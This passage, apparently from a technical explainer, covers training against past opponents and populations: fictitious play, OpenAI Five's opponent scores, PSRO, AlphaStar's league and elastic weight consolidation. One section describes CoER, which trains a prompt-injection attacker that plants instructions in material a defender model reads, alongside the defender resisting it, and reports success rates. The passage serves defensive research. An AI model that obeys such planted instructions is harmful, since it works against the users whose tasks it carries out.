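| Play | Both choose | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Score of rock, paper, scissors against those totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
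| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1, 1 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1, −2, 1 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1, −1, 0 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1, 1, −2 |
| 10 | Paper | 4, 3, 3 | 0, 1, −1 |

After the third play, for example, paper would have beaten the one rock and drawn with the two papers, for a score of 1. Scissors would have beaten both papers and lost to the rock, also for a score of 1, so the players switch to scissors.

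The scores after play 10 are the same as after play 1, so the choices in plays 2 to 10 repeat forever. The players keep switching, but over time they choose each move about equally often. After 100 plays, each player has chosen rock 34 times, paper 33 times and scissors 33 times.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages always approach an equilibrium if two players have finitely many choices and one wins what the other loses, but her theorem doesn't establish how fast. If the players in the example keep their last choice when another is equally good, they play rock once, paper three times and scissors six times in the first ten plays. Their runs of the same choice then get longer, and after 109 plays the totals are still 28 for rock, 36 for paper and 45 for scissors.

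The theorem also doesn't extend to every kind of game. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave an example in which the players' interests are only partly opposed and the averages never settle.

### Fictitious self-play

Real games have too many strategies to list, so Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) introduced fictitious self-play, which approximates both parts of the method by learning. The agent uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to its opponents' average strategy. It uses supervised learning to approximate its own average strategy by imitating a record of its past play.

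When a game has several steps, averaging old policies' choices at each step can give a different strategy from picking one policy at random for each game. Suppose one old version of the robot takes the back corridor in 90% of games and always turns left there, while another takes it in 10% of games and always turns right. If the engineers pick one of the two at random for each game, the robot turns left nine times for every right turn in that corridor. Averaging the two policies' choices there would give an even split. Imitating recorded games gets the proportions right, because the first version supplies nine times as many examples from the corridor.

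Robinson's theorem applies to this average, not to the latest best response. After 100 plays in the table's game, an opponent who best responds to the average wins only 50.5% of the time, counting a draw as half a win. The latest best response is to always play paper, which loses to scissors every time.

Engineers get the theorem's guarantee only if they deploy the average, either by using the network that imitates it or by storing the old versions and picking one at random before each game. Many systems instead deploy the latest network and use past versions only as training opponents. This often works, because a network changes a little at a time and can learn to handle many past opponents at once. But the guarantee from fictitious play doesn't cover the latest network, so engineers should test its exploitability directly.

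### Which past opponents to choose

Bansal and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots against old versions of their opponents because they wanted agents that could beat random older versions of themselves. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* describes their sampling rule, which has one setting, δ, between 0 and 1. If M checkpoints are stored, the rule picks an opponent uniformly at random from those between positions δM and M. With δ = 0 it uses the whole history, with δ = 0.5 the newer half, and with δ = 1 only the latest version.

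The comparison tested several such rules in the ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors described earlier. The chances in this table assume 100 stored checkpoints.

| Rule | Chance of the newest | Chance of the tenth newest | Chance of the oldest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 100% | 0% | 0% | Cycled |
| Strong preference for recent | 61% | 0.6% | 0.006% | Cycled |
| Newer half | 2% | 2% | 0% | Lost to opponents just outside the half |
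| Whole history | 1% | 1% | 1% | Beat most earlier versions |

Only training on the whole history came close to steady progress. Dropping the earlier half let old policies exploit the new one and produced more win rates near 0% or 100%. The paper attributes this to overfitting to a smaller set of opponents.

The experimenters' rule favored recent opponents to correct what they saw as a bias toward early checkpoints. Early checkpoints are available for longer as the history grows, so they get picked more often over the whole run. If the history gains one checkpoint per game, the first one will be the opponent about seven times in 500 games, on average, and the 250th less than once.

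This isn't a bias under fictitious play, where each new version should respond to the average of all past versions, weighted equally at the time. The new rule made each checkpoint's weight fall with the square of its distance from the end, so about 94% of games were against the ten newest versions. The paper suggests that this overcorrected, and the cycling supports that.

The whole-history agent still changed its style during training, from playing like a rock player to playing like a paper player. The experimenters think it switched because more of its stored opponents now played rock. Fictitious play predicts this switch. These results come from single runs, and the paper warns that they may not carry over to more complex games.

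### OpenAI Five's opponent scores

Another option is to choose past opponents by difficulty. AlphaStar, covered in the next section, favours opponents that beat the agent most often. OpenAI used a different rule for OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019.

According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 80% of its training games were against its current version and 20% against past ones. Each past opponent i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system worked as follows:

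1. Every ten training iterations, store the current agent and give it the highest score that any past opponent has.
2. When a game needs a past opponent, choose opponent i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ).
3. If the current agent wins, lower the opponent's score, where N is the number of stored opponents and η is 0.01:

   new qᵢ = qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

4. If the current agent loses, leave the score unchanged.

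Dividing by pᵢ cancels the effect of how often an opponent plays. If the current agent beats opponent i with probability wᵢ, then each game against a past opponent lowers qᵢ on average by

pᵢ × wᵢ × η / (N pᵢ) = η wᵢ / N

An opponent's score therefore falls in proportion to how often the agent beats it. Suppose there are 100 stored opponents, and the agent beats one 99% of the time and another 50% of the time. After about 20,000 games against past opponents, the gap between their scores grows by about 1, which multiplies the harder opponent's chance of being chosen, relative to the easier one's, by 2.7.

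The rule also responds to forgetting. If the agent can no longer beat an old opponent, that opponent's score stops falling while the other scores keep falling, so the agent plays it more often. But this is slow. If the agent beats the other 99 opponents half the time, it takes roughly 90,000 games against past opponents for the forgotten opponent's share of those games to rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

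OpenAI's researchers found that when the agent was improving quickly, older opponents had very low scores and rarely played. When progress slowed, the agent met a much wider range of its past versions.

OpenAI Five's success shows that this scheme can work in a large game, but not how much the past opponents contributed. The team reports that cost kept it from testing many details of the system separately. The team's measure of progress would also have missed some relapses. It rated each new version through games against reference agents of similar strength, and avoided agents that the new version was expected to beat more than 85% of the time. A version that had started losing to a much older and weaker agent could therefore have kept a good rating.

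### What to store when the history is too long

A long run can produce thousands of checkpoints, many of them nearly identical. Researchers in evolutionary computing worked on this problem well before deep reinforcement learning.

Rosin and Belew (1997) kept the best individual from each generation in a *hall of fame* and tested new individuals against a sample of its members. This method is simple and doesn't require comparing stored opponents with each other, but the store still grows with every generation. It can also fill up with champions that all win in the same way and leave out weaker opponents with unusual strategies.

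Edwin de Jong's *Pareto archives* treat each opponent as a separate test. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well against every stored opponent and better against at least one. The archive keeps the policies that no other policy dominates, along with the opponents needed to tell policies apart.

| Policy | Opponent X | Opponent Y | Opponent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Win | Win | Loss |
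| B | Win | Loss | Loss |
| C | Loss | Loss | Win |

Here A dominates B, so the archive can drop B. C wins only one match but stays, because it is the only policy that beats Z. An archive based on average results would rank B and C equally and might drop C.

With B gone, X and Y give the same results for the remaining policies. If the engineers delete Y as redundant, they can't detect a later policy that beats X but loses to Y. They therefore risk missing some relapses if they limit the archive's size. Without a limit, the archive can become very large, because few policies dominate others in a game with many separate skills. Rock, paper and scissors, for example, would all stay in the archive.

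Ficici and Pollack's *Nash memory* (2003) keeps one set of strategies that are in the current equilibrium mixture and another set that used to be in it and might be needed again. When the search finds a strategy that beats the mixture, the method calculates a new equilibrium from that strategy and both sets.

Suppose the mixture is only rock and the search finds paper. Paper becomes the mixture, and rock moves to the second set. When the search then finds scissors, the method calculates the equilibrium of all three, which plays each one a third of the time. Without the second set, it would have compared only paper and scissors and chosen scissors. Rock would then have beaten scissors, and paper would have beaten rock, so the method would have cycled.

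Nash memory also produces a mixture of strategies that engineers can deploy instead of relying on the latest one. The mixture is safe only against the strategies in memory, though, and the second set can hold only a limited number of strategies. If it drops one that is still needed, the cycle can start again.

### Programs that fight in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested how history length affects programs written by a language model. The programs, called warriors, compete in the game Core War, where they share one computer memory and each is written to crash the others and be the last one running. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modified warriors, and a MAP-Elites search kept the best of each type. The round's winner joined the list of past champions.

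Each new warrior trained against only the previous champion when the history length was 1, and against up to ten past champions at once when it was 10. The researchers ran each version from 96 different starting warriors and counted the groups of three champions that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The longer history reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

This is good evidence that past opponents reduce cycling, because the comparison covers many runs and varies only the history. But fewer cycles don't always mean better play. Part of the reduction could have come from champions changing less from round to round. In a group of ten past champions, the newest makes up only a tenth of the opposition, so the training task changes little each round. Similar champions may also draw with each other, which would lower the count because a cycle needs three clear wins.

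Some of the cycles may have been caused by forgetting. The experiment doesn't test whether one program could have beaten all three champions in a cycle. The search did find a strong general program, which beat or drew with about 85% of the human-written warriors.

The history also wasn't necessary for general progress. Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. At every history length, including 1, the champions beat or drew with a larger share of these warriors as the rounds went on. Training against an opponent that changes every round can apparently produce more broadly capable warriors than training against a fixed one. In a separate test, warriors trained against a single fixed opponent beat or drew with only 28% of the human-written ones on average.

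### Past attackers and defenders in CoER

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains both an attacker and a defender against past opponents in a contest over prompt injection. As in GPT-Red, the attacker plants instructions in material the defender reads, and it can try again later in the same task after seeing how the defender reacted. The defender earns a full reward only if it completes the task safely.

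In 40% of the attacked training tasks, the current attacker faced the current defender. In 25%, a past attacker faced the current defender, and in another 25%, the current attacker faced a past defender. The remaining 10% used fixed attack templates. Robinson's theorem doesn't cover this contest, because both sides can do badly if the attack fails and the defender doesn't finish the task.

Each side had room for only four past versions. The system chose them partly at random, with weights based on average reward:

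weight = version's average reward − lowest average reward + 0.01

Three versions with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would get weights of 0.21, 0.11 and 0.01, so the weakest would rarely be chosen. This rule favours strong opponents, but it isn't a good way to catch relapses. If the defender later forgot how to resist an old attack that was weak on average, the attacker that used it would probably already be out of the pool and would play no new games that could raise its score.

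Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of this training. The versions that included past opponents used them in half of the attacked tasks. The first two columns show how the defenders did on 1,187 test cases, and the last shows how often the trained attackers succeeded against the original model.

| Who met past opponents | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely | Attacker's success |
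|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 28.48% | 51.73% | 57.40% |
| Defender only | 27.97% | 52.15% | 58.20% |
| Attacker only | 27.55% | 52.65% | 63.10% |
| Both | 26.37% | 54.09% | 65.65% |

The effect on defence was small. Using past opponents on both sides prevented 25 more attacks out of 1,187 than using none. The gap was similar, at 2.4 percentage points, when the researchers repeated the evaluation with three random seeds. But they trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain the gap.

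The attacker gained more, with a success rate about eight points higher. This fits the GPT-Red result that attackers trained against a single defender tend to learn a narrow set of strategies.

The comparison also doesn't measure forgetting, because all four defenders faced one fixed attacker and not a series of attackers from earlier in training.

### Past attackers as a source of examples

After this training, Zhang and colleagues had two stronger language models carry out tasks under attack from the saved attackers. They kept the runs that were both safe and successful, and trained the defender to imitate them. Attack success in the main test fell from 25.8% to 0.2%.

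To measure how much the saved attackers mattered, the researchers prepared a second set of examples using fixed attacks, with the same teachers and amount of data. Of the 1,187 attacks, 107 succeeded against the defender trained on those examples, compared with 3 against the defender trained on examples from the saved attackers. Using saved attackers to prepare examples made a much larger difference than using past opponents during reinforcement learning.

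Part of the improvement comes from familiarity, because the test attacker came from the same training run as the attackers that produced the examples. When four saved attackers each had two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5% of cases. In a separate test, where GPT-5.4 wrote attacks with goals of a kind absent from training, imitation lowered attack success only from 15.8% to 14.1%. The defender improved more on another outside test with fixed attacks, where attack success fell from 17.4% to 2.0% in the harder version.

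The GPT-5.4 result also shows why a failed search for new attacks is weak evidence of safety. When the researchers kept training their own attacker against the finished defender, its success rate never rose above 0.6%. An attacker from outside the training process succeeded far more often, although on different tasks.

### What past opponents cost

The agent learns little from games against weak opponents. As calculated earlier, an opponent that the agent beats 99% of the time provides about 4% as much learning signal as an equal one. If four fifths of a long history consists of such opponents and the rest are equals, uniform sampling gives the agent about 23% of the signal it would get from equal opponents alone. OpenAI's fixed share limited this loss, because 80% of the games would still have been against an equal even if every past opponent had been useless.

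Storing past opponents takes fewer resources than running them. OpenAI Five had about 159 million weights, so a copy takes roughly 0.6 gigabytes and a thousand copies fit on an ordinary disk. But large language models have to be loaded onto graphics processors before they can play. CoER generated training games on 40 processors and used 16 of them to run past attackers and defenders, even with only four of each.

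Training against past opponents also can't prepare an agent for strategies that none of them used. In self-play, those opponents are all earlier versions of the same agent and may share its blind spots. Gleave and colleagues studied a runner that Bansal and colleagues had trained against many old blockers, and this training didn't prepare it for the contorted pose.

OpenAI Five did much better when OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although in 3,140 of those wins the human team quit early. Twenty-nine teams beat it in a total of 42 games, so at least one team won more than once.

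## Training a population of agents

A population can include past versions of an agent as well as opponents trained specifically to beat that agent. Together, the population's members can have a wider range of skills than any single member. There is good evidence that populations make agents harder to beat, but much less evidence on whether they prevent forgetting.

### Policy-space response oracles

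Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general method for growing a population, called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. An oracle here is any procedure that looks for a best response, such as a reinforcement learning run. The method starts with one policy and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
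2. Treat the table as a game in which each side picks a policy, and solve it for a mixture, for example its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and fill in the missing cells of the table.

Suppose the population starts with only a rock player, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its score |
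|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any choice | 0 |

As in Nash memory, rock stays available after it drops out of the mixture in round 2, and it becomes useful again when scissors arrives. If the round 3 mixture plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the three choices score

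rock: s − p
paper: r − s
scissors: p − r

At equilibrium, none of these can be above zero. They add up to zero, so all three must be zero, which means r = p = s = 1/3. No new policy can beat this mixture, so the method stops.

Training depends heavily on the mixture chosen in step 2. If all the weight goes to the newest policy, training cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back. Equal weights give fictitious play. Using the equilibrium as the mixture gives an older method called double oracle. It always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game with finitely many strategies if one side wins what the other loses and every best response is exact. In the worst case it has to find every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

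As with fictitious play, the guarantee covers the mixture, not the newest policy. Scissors, the newest policy here, loses to rock, the oldest.

### When the response is only approximate

In a large game, the oracle is a training run that stops before it finds the best response. Suppose the response to rock in round 1 plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40%. It beats rock, so it enters the population and takes all the weight in the equilibrium. Against this half-trained policy, paper scores 0.4 and scissors only 0.2, so paper is the best response in the next round. PSRO needs an extra round to reach scissors, and the half-trained policy stays in the population although the final mixture doesn't need it.

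Failing to find the response at all is worse. If training in round 2 never discovers scissors, nothing in the population beats paper. The method then appears to have converged on "always paper", which loses every game to scissors. Only a separate search for opponents can reveal the mistake.

Lanctot and colleagues also found that a new policy trained against the exact equilibrium may do badly against opponents with zero weight, because it never plays them in training. They therefore give each of the n policies a probability of at least γ/n of being chosen as the opponent. With ten policies and γ = 0.4, even an opponent with zero weight in the equilibrium appears in at least 4% of games, so training also keeps exercising old defences. Of the values of γ they tried in a small version of poker, 0.4 reduced exploitability the most.

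The same researchers tested how badly agents overfit to a training partner. In their laser tag game, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The researchers trained several pairs from different random starts, then swapped partners between pairs. They compared ordinary independent learning with a parallel version of PSRO that trains a fixed number of policies, called levels, at the same time. The table shows what share of their reward agents lost after a swap.

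| Map | Independent learners | Mixture of ten levels | Top level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Middle | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

The mixture reduced the loss on every map. Using only the top level gave a larger loss than the mixture on two maps but a slightly smaller one on the largest map, although the paper's text describes it as larger on all three. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with a mixture of three levels and 15.6% with five, and going from five to ten made little difference.

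In poker, PSRO improved faster at first than a neural version of fictitious self-play, but it levelled off and ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because PSRO picks one whole policy at the start of each game, while fictitious self-play learns an average strategy for each decision. PSRO still did better against fixed, weaker opponents, because its policies had learned to recognise and exploit those opponents' mistakes.

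### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used a more elaborate population for AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a game in which players choose one of three races with different units, gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a *league* that began with 12 learning agents and regularly added frozen copies of them, reaching almost 900 copies after 44 days. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

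DeepMind trained the league's three main agents, one for each race, to be strong against everyone. They played 35% of their games as self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were set aside for relapses, and were played against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past *main exploiters*. If there were no such opponents, these games became self-play.

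The three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. When a main exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy of it. The exploiter then restarted from a network that imitated human play, which made it more likely to find a different weakness.

The six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that beat the whole league. They trained against all past players, and each had a 25% chance of restarting whenever the league stored a copy.

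### Weighting opponents by how often they win

Sampling past players equally would have wasted many games on opponents that the agents almost always beat. For an agent A, the league instead chose a past opponent B with probability

f(x_B) / sum of f(x_C) over all candidate opponents C

where x_B is the chance that A beats B. The usual choice was

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

A larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. For main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, the league used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents about as strong as the agent. The learnability score for levels uses the same formula.

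The table applies these rules to three invented opponents, with p = 2.

| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Equal sampling | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 99% | 33% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Recent version | 70% | 33% | 10% | 68% |
| Exploiter | 10% | 33% | 90% | 29% |

If the agent forgot how to play against the old version and its win rate fell to 50%, the (1 − x)² rule would raise that opponent's share from 0.01% to 22%. This is much faster than the change in OpenAI Five's opponent scores, provided the measured win rate is up to date. An opponent that the agent always beats gets no training games under either formula, so the measured win rate against it could become outdated. Vinyals and colleagues therefore ran separate evaluation games throughout training to keep the win rates current.

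### Results against past versions

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in smaller experiments on one map with one race. At each stage of training, they recorded the agent's lowest win rate against any past version, then averaged these rates over time. They calculated Elo ratings from games against a separate set of test agents.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
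|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that lost most of its games against at least one of its past versions. Its Elo rating was only 21 points below the best, so a developer who relied on the rating would probably have missed the problem. Training only against past versions gave much better retention but weaker agents, while the half-and-half mix did well on both measures.

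Simply including past versions produced almost all of the improvement in retention. Weighting them by difficulty raised the Elo rating by 130 but the lowest win rate by only one point. The experiment can't distinguish forgetting from cycling because it had no joint-training test.

These runs used only main agents, so the 71% is not a result for the full league. When Vinyals and colleagues added main exploiters, the main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 and the population's relative performance rose from 6% to 35%. Adding league exploiters raised these figures to 1,824 and 62%. This is good evidence that exploiters make the main agents stronger and the population harder to exploit, but the figures don't measure retention.

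The full training run gives indirect evidence. Vinyals and colleagues counted groups of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. About 3 million of these groups included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains part of the gap. But newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the equilibrium over all players put most of its weight on recent players. The main agents therefore seem to have made steady progress while the exploiters cycled.

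The league may not be the only cause of this. Every agent began by imitating human games, and training penalized it for moving away from that style, which could have preserved some skills by itself.

### Several adversaries for one robot

A population can help without storing any past versions. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated robots to move forward while an adversary added its own motor commands to the robot's at every step, with at most a quarter of the robot's strength.

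The paper gives the example of a robot walking east in a strong side wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south. With several adversaries, once the robot learns to resist the north wind, another adversary is rewarded for pushing from the south. Eventually the robot has to learn to handle both winds.

One method trains a robot against several adversaries that start from different random weights, picking one at random for each attempt. The robot learns from every attempt, while each adversary learns only from the attempts it was picked for.

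To test the result, the researchers swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots that had trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs. Robots that had trained with three adversaries generally did well against all of them. When GPT-Red's attackers trained against a single defender, they had a similar problem to the robots that had trained with one adversary.

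The researchers also changed the friction of different body parts and measured the average reward over ten training runs. The table includes results for robots that trained with randomly varied friction and mass instead of an adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Two-legged cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
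| Four-legged ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Using three adversaries instead of one raised the hopper's reward by 75% but had almost no effect on the ant. In tests with up to 11 adversaries, the hopper's results improved up to three and then began to decline. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same, so each adversary got less training as the population grew. They suspect that this caused the decline but didn't test it separately.

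The swaps show that training against one adversary leads to narrow learning, but they don't measure whether the robot forgets. All the adversaries keep changing, so they could all stop using an old attack and leave the robot without practice against it. Storing frozen copies of each adversary would fix this.

### Specialists for different levels

The agents in a population can also train on different levels. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and pairs each course with its own agent. The method also tests agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent if another does better, so a solution to one course can be the starting point for a harder one. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the result as an expanding tree of challenges and their solutions.

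This arrangement protects old skills because training an agent on one course doesn't change the weights of another course's agent. If engineers keep a door specialist but stop training it, its success rate at doors stays at 95% however long the obstacle specialist trains, so the pair retains both skills even if neither agent has both.

To use the specialists, though, the engineers need a way to choose between them. Suppose each specialist passes 95% of its own levels and 20% of the other's. If the choice is right 90% of the time, the overall success rate is

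0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

A random choice would give 57.5%. The specialists may both fail to cross a room that has a narrow door and a moving obstacle, because neither has practised the two skills together.

Choosing which agent to play is even harder when the opponent can hide its strategy until the game starts. The engineers then have to pick a specialist at random from a mixture or train one agent to recognise the opponent and adapt.

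### Choosing levels and opponents together

How dangerous an opponent is can depend on the level. A robot might easily avoid a fast chaser in a corridor but not in an open hall. Suppose its regret is as follows:

| Level | Against a blocker | Against a chaser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Hall | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Yard | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.43 | |

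A teacher that picks the hardest level and the hardest opponent separately will choose the corridor and the blocker, where the regret is 0.6. It misses the chaser in the hall, where the regret is 0.8.

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan et al., 2023) searches for such combinations in two-player games. It keeps a population of opponents of varying skill and gives each one its own level buffer. It adds a new level to an opponent's buffer when the agent has high regret on that level against that opponent. If there is only one level, the method becomes a version of AlphaStar's opponent weighting that uses regret instead of win rates.

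Separate buffers should help with retention, because a level that is hard only against an old opponent doesn't compete for space with levels that are hard against the newest one. The method also has a minimax-regret guarantee at equilibrium. It outperformed several strong baselines in competitive games, but those results don't measure retention.

### Cost and near-copies

An obvious objection to populations is that they take too much compute. AlphaStar's 12 learners each used 32 of Google's specialised AI processors for 44 days, or about 16,900 processor-days in total. PSRO also needs compute to fill in its payoff table. At 400 games per opponent, the hundredth policy has to play 39,600 games against the other 99.

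Work on this problem continues. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to need less experience of the game, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to avoid simulating the game.

The other common objection is that populations fill up with near-copies. The harm depends on how the mixture weights them. Suppose a population has one rock player, one scissors player and eight nearly identical paper players. With equal weights, paper makes up 80% of the opposition, and the next policy will mostly learn to beat paper. With equilibrium weights, the eight paper players get one third of the weight in total, so the near-copies have little effect on what the next policy learns. They still take up storage and evaluation games, and a training run that produces another paper player adds almost nothing.

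A *diversity objective* tries to prevent this by rewarding new policies for being different:

training target = score against the mixture + λ × difference from existing policies

where λ sets the importance of being different. Lanctot and colleagues suggested penalising similar policies as a next step for PSRO. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites later work on two measures of difference. *Behavioural diversity* compares what the policies do, and *response diversity* compares their results against a range of opponents.

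Either measure can reward useless differences. Two door policies might behave differently only because one waves its arm on the way through, which doesn't change the result. A policy can also have unusual results because it loses to opponents that all the other policies beat. If λ is too large, the population will become more varied but weaker.

A formal objective isn't always necessary. In the robot experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues found that random starting weights and random variation in training were enough for their purposes, while AlphaStar's exploiters restarted from a network with varied human strategies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters explicit goals and found them much better at identifying weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

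### One network for the whole population

PSRO is also inefficient because each new policy usually has to relearn basic skills. In *NeuPL* (neural population learning), a single network represents the whole population. The network receives a description of an opponent mixture as an extra input and plays the policy for that mixture.

*NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) arranges the policies in a sequence. Each policy trains against the equilibrium mixture of those before it, and all of them keep training together. A policy that was poor at first can therefore still improve, whereas PSRO would freeze it.

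This arrangement also avoids extra training on some near-copies. If policy 4 is too weak to get any weight in the equilibrium, policy 5 gets the same target mixture as policy 4. The network then receives the same input for both, so they are the same policy. The number of distinct policies grows only when a new one gets weight in the equilibrium.

The main experiments used *running-with-scissors*, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around collecting items. Each player sees only a small area ahead and has to work out what the opponent is collecting. Early in training, three of the policies specialised in rock, paper and scissors. A fourth then learned to observe its opponent and collect the items that would beat it, and a fifth learned to deceive the fourth.

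Liu and colleagues compared a NeuPL population of up to eight policies with PSRO populations of eight. NeuPL's population performed better even when PSRO had made twice as many training updates. It also performed better when each new PSRO policy started from the previous one's weights.

Another test suggests that shared skills were the reason. The researchers trained new agents to beat a fixed mixture of four or seven strong policies. Agents that started from random weights failed despite long training, while agents that reused parts of the NeuPL network succeeded. The shared network had learned to interpret observations and retain information about the opponent's behavior, and the new agents could build on this.

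Raising the population limit above eight brought little benefit, and the number of distinct policies levelled off at 12 even when the limit was higher. The best size varied between tasks, as the spinning-top account would predict, with about three adversaries for the hopper and about five levels for laser tag. All of these experiments measured performance against new opponents or other populations. To find the size needed for retention, engineers could train populations of one, three and eight with the same total computation and test every checkpoint on the same sets of past failures.

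A shared network also lacks the protection that separate specialists have, because an update for policy 8 changes weights that policy 1 uses. The population can therefore forget in the same way as a single agent. NeuPL reduces this risk by continuing to train every distinct policy, but that works only while the policy's target stays the same. When the fourth policy in running-with-scissors learned to counter its opponents, the fifth policy's target switched entirely to beating the fourth. Training then stopped reinforcing the fifth policy's earlier behavior, unless another policy still used it.

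## Protecting old skills inside the network

Replay, past opponents and populations all change what the agent practises. Engineers can also leave the curriculum as it is and limit how far training moves the network from its old weights or behaviour. These limits have reduced forgetting in several experiments, but most used a fixed sequence of tasks instead of an adversary.

### Elastic weight consolidation

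Some of the robot's weights are essential for getting through doors, while others hardly affect it. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, makes it costly to change the essential ones. While the network learns a new task B, training minimises

L_B(w) + sum over i of ½ λ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

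Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the network learned the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ is the weight's *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the network's outputs on the old task depend on that weight. Near a good solution, Fisher information approximates the curvature of the old loss, so the penalty estimates how much that loss will rise. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

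Suppose the robot has only two weights, and both are 0 when it has learned the door task. Their Fisher values are 10 and 0.1. To avoid moving obstacles, the robot needs the two weights to add up to 2, so its obstacle loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The table compares where training ends up with λ = 1 when the springs' stiffnesses are the Fisher values and when both springs have the average stiffness of 5.05.

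| Training on obstacles | w₁ | w₂ | Obstacle loss | Rise in door loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Equal springs | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Elastic weight consolidation moves the weight that the door skill barely depends on and leaves the other almost unchanged. Equal springs do more damage to the door skill and block half of the new learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that learned to read digits with shuffled pixels. Equal springs reduced forgetting but kept the networks from learning the next task properly, while elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting and still let them learn it.

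The method helps much less if the new task needs to change the important weight. If the obstacle loss were ½(w₁ − 2)², w₁ would stop at 0.18 and the loss would fall only from 2 to 1.65. With a smaller λ, the robot would learn more about obstacles but forget more about doors.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, returning to some games several times. Each game was worth at most 1 point, which an agent earned by playing at human level. Agents without the penalty stayed below 1 point in total, while agents with it learned several games. Besides the penalty, these agents had a module that recognised the current game, and a separate replay buffer and a few reserved weights for each game.

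The agents still scored lower than ten separate networks would have. A likely reason is that the Fisher values underestimate the importance of some weights. In a test on a single game, the agent's score fell after changes to the weights that, according to these values, should have had no effect.

### When the penalties pile up

An adversarial curriculum can run for hundreds of rounds, and a new set of springs for each fixed failure would eventually leave the network little freedom to learn. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, therefore keep one running total of the Fisher values:

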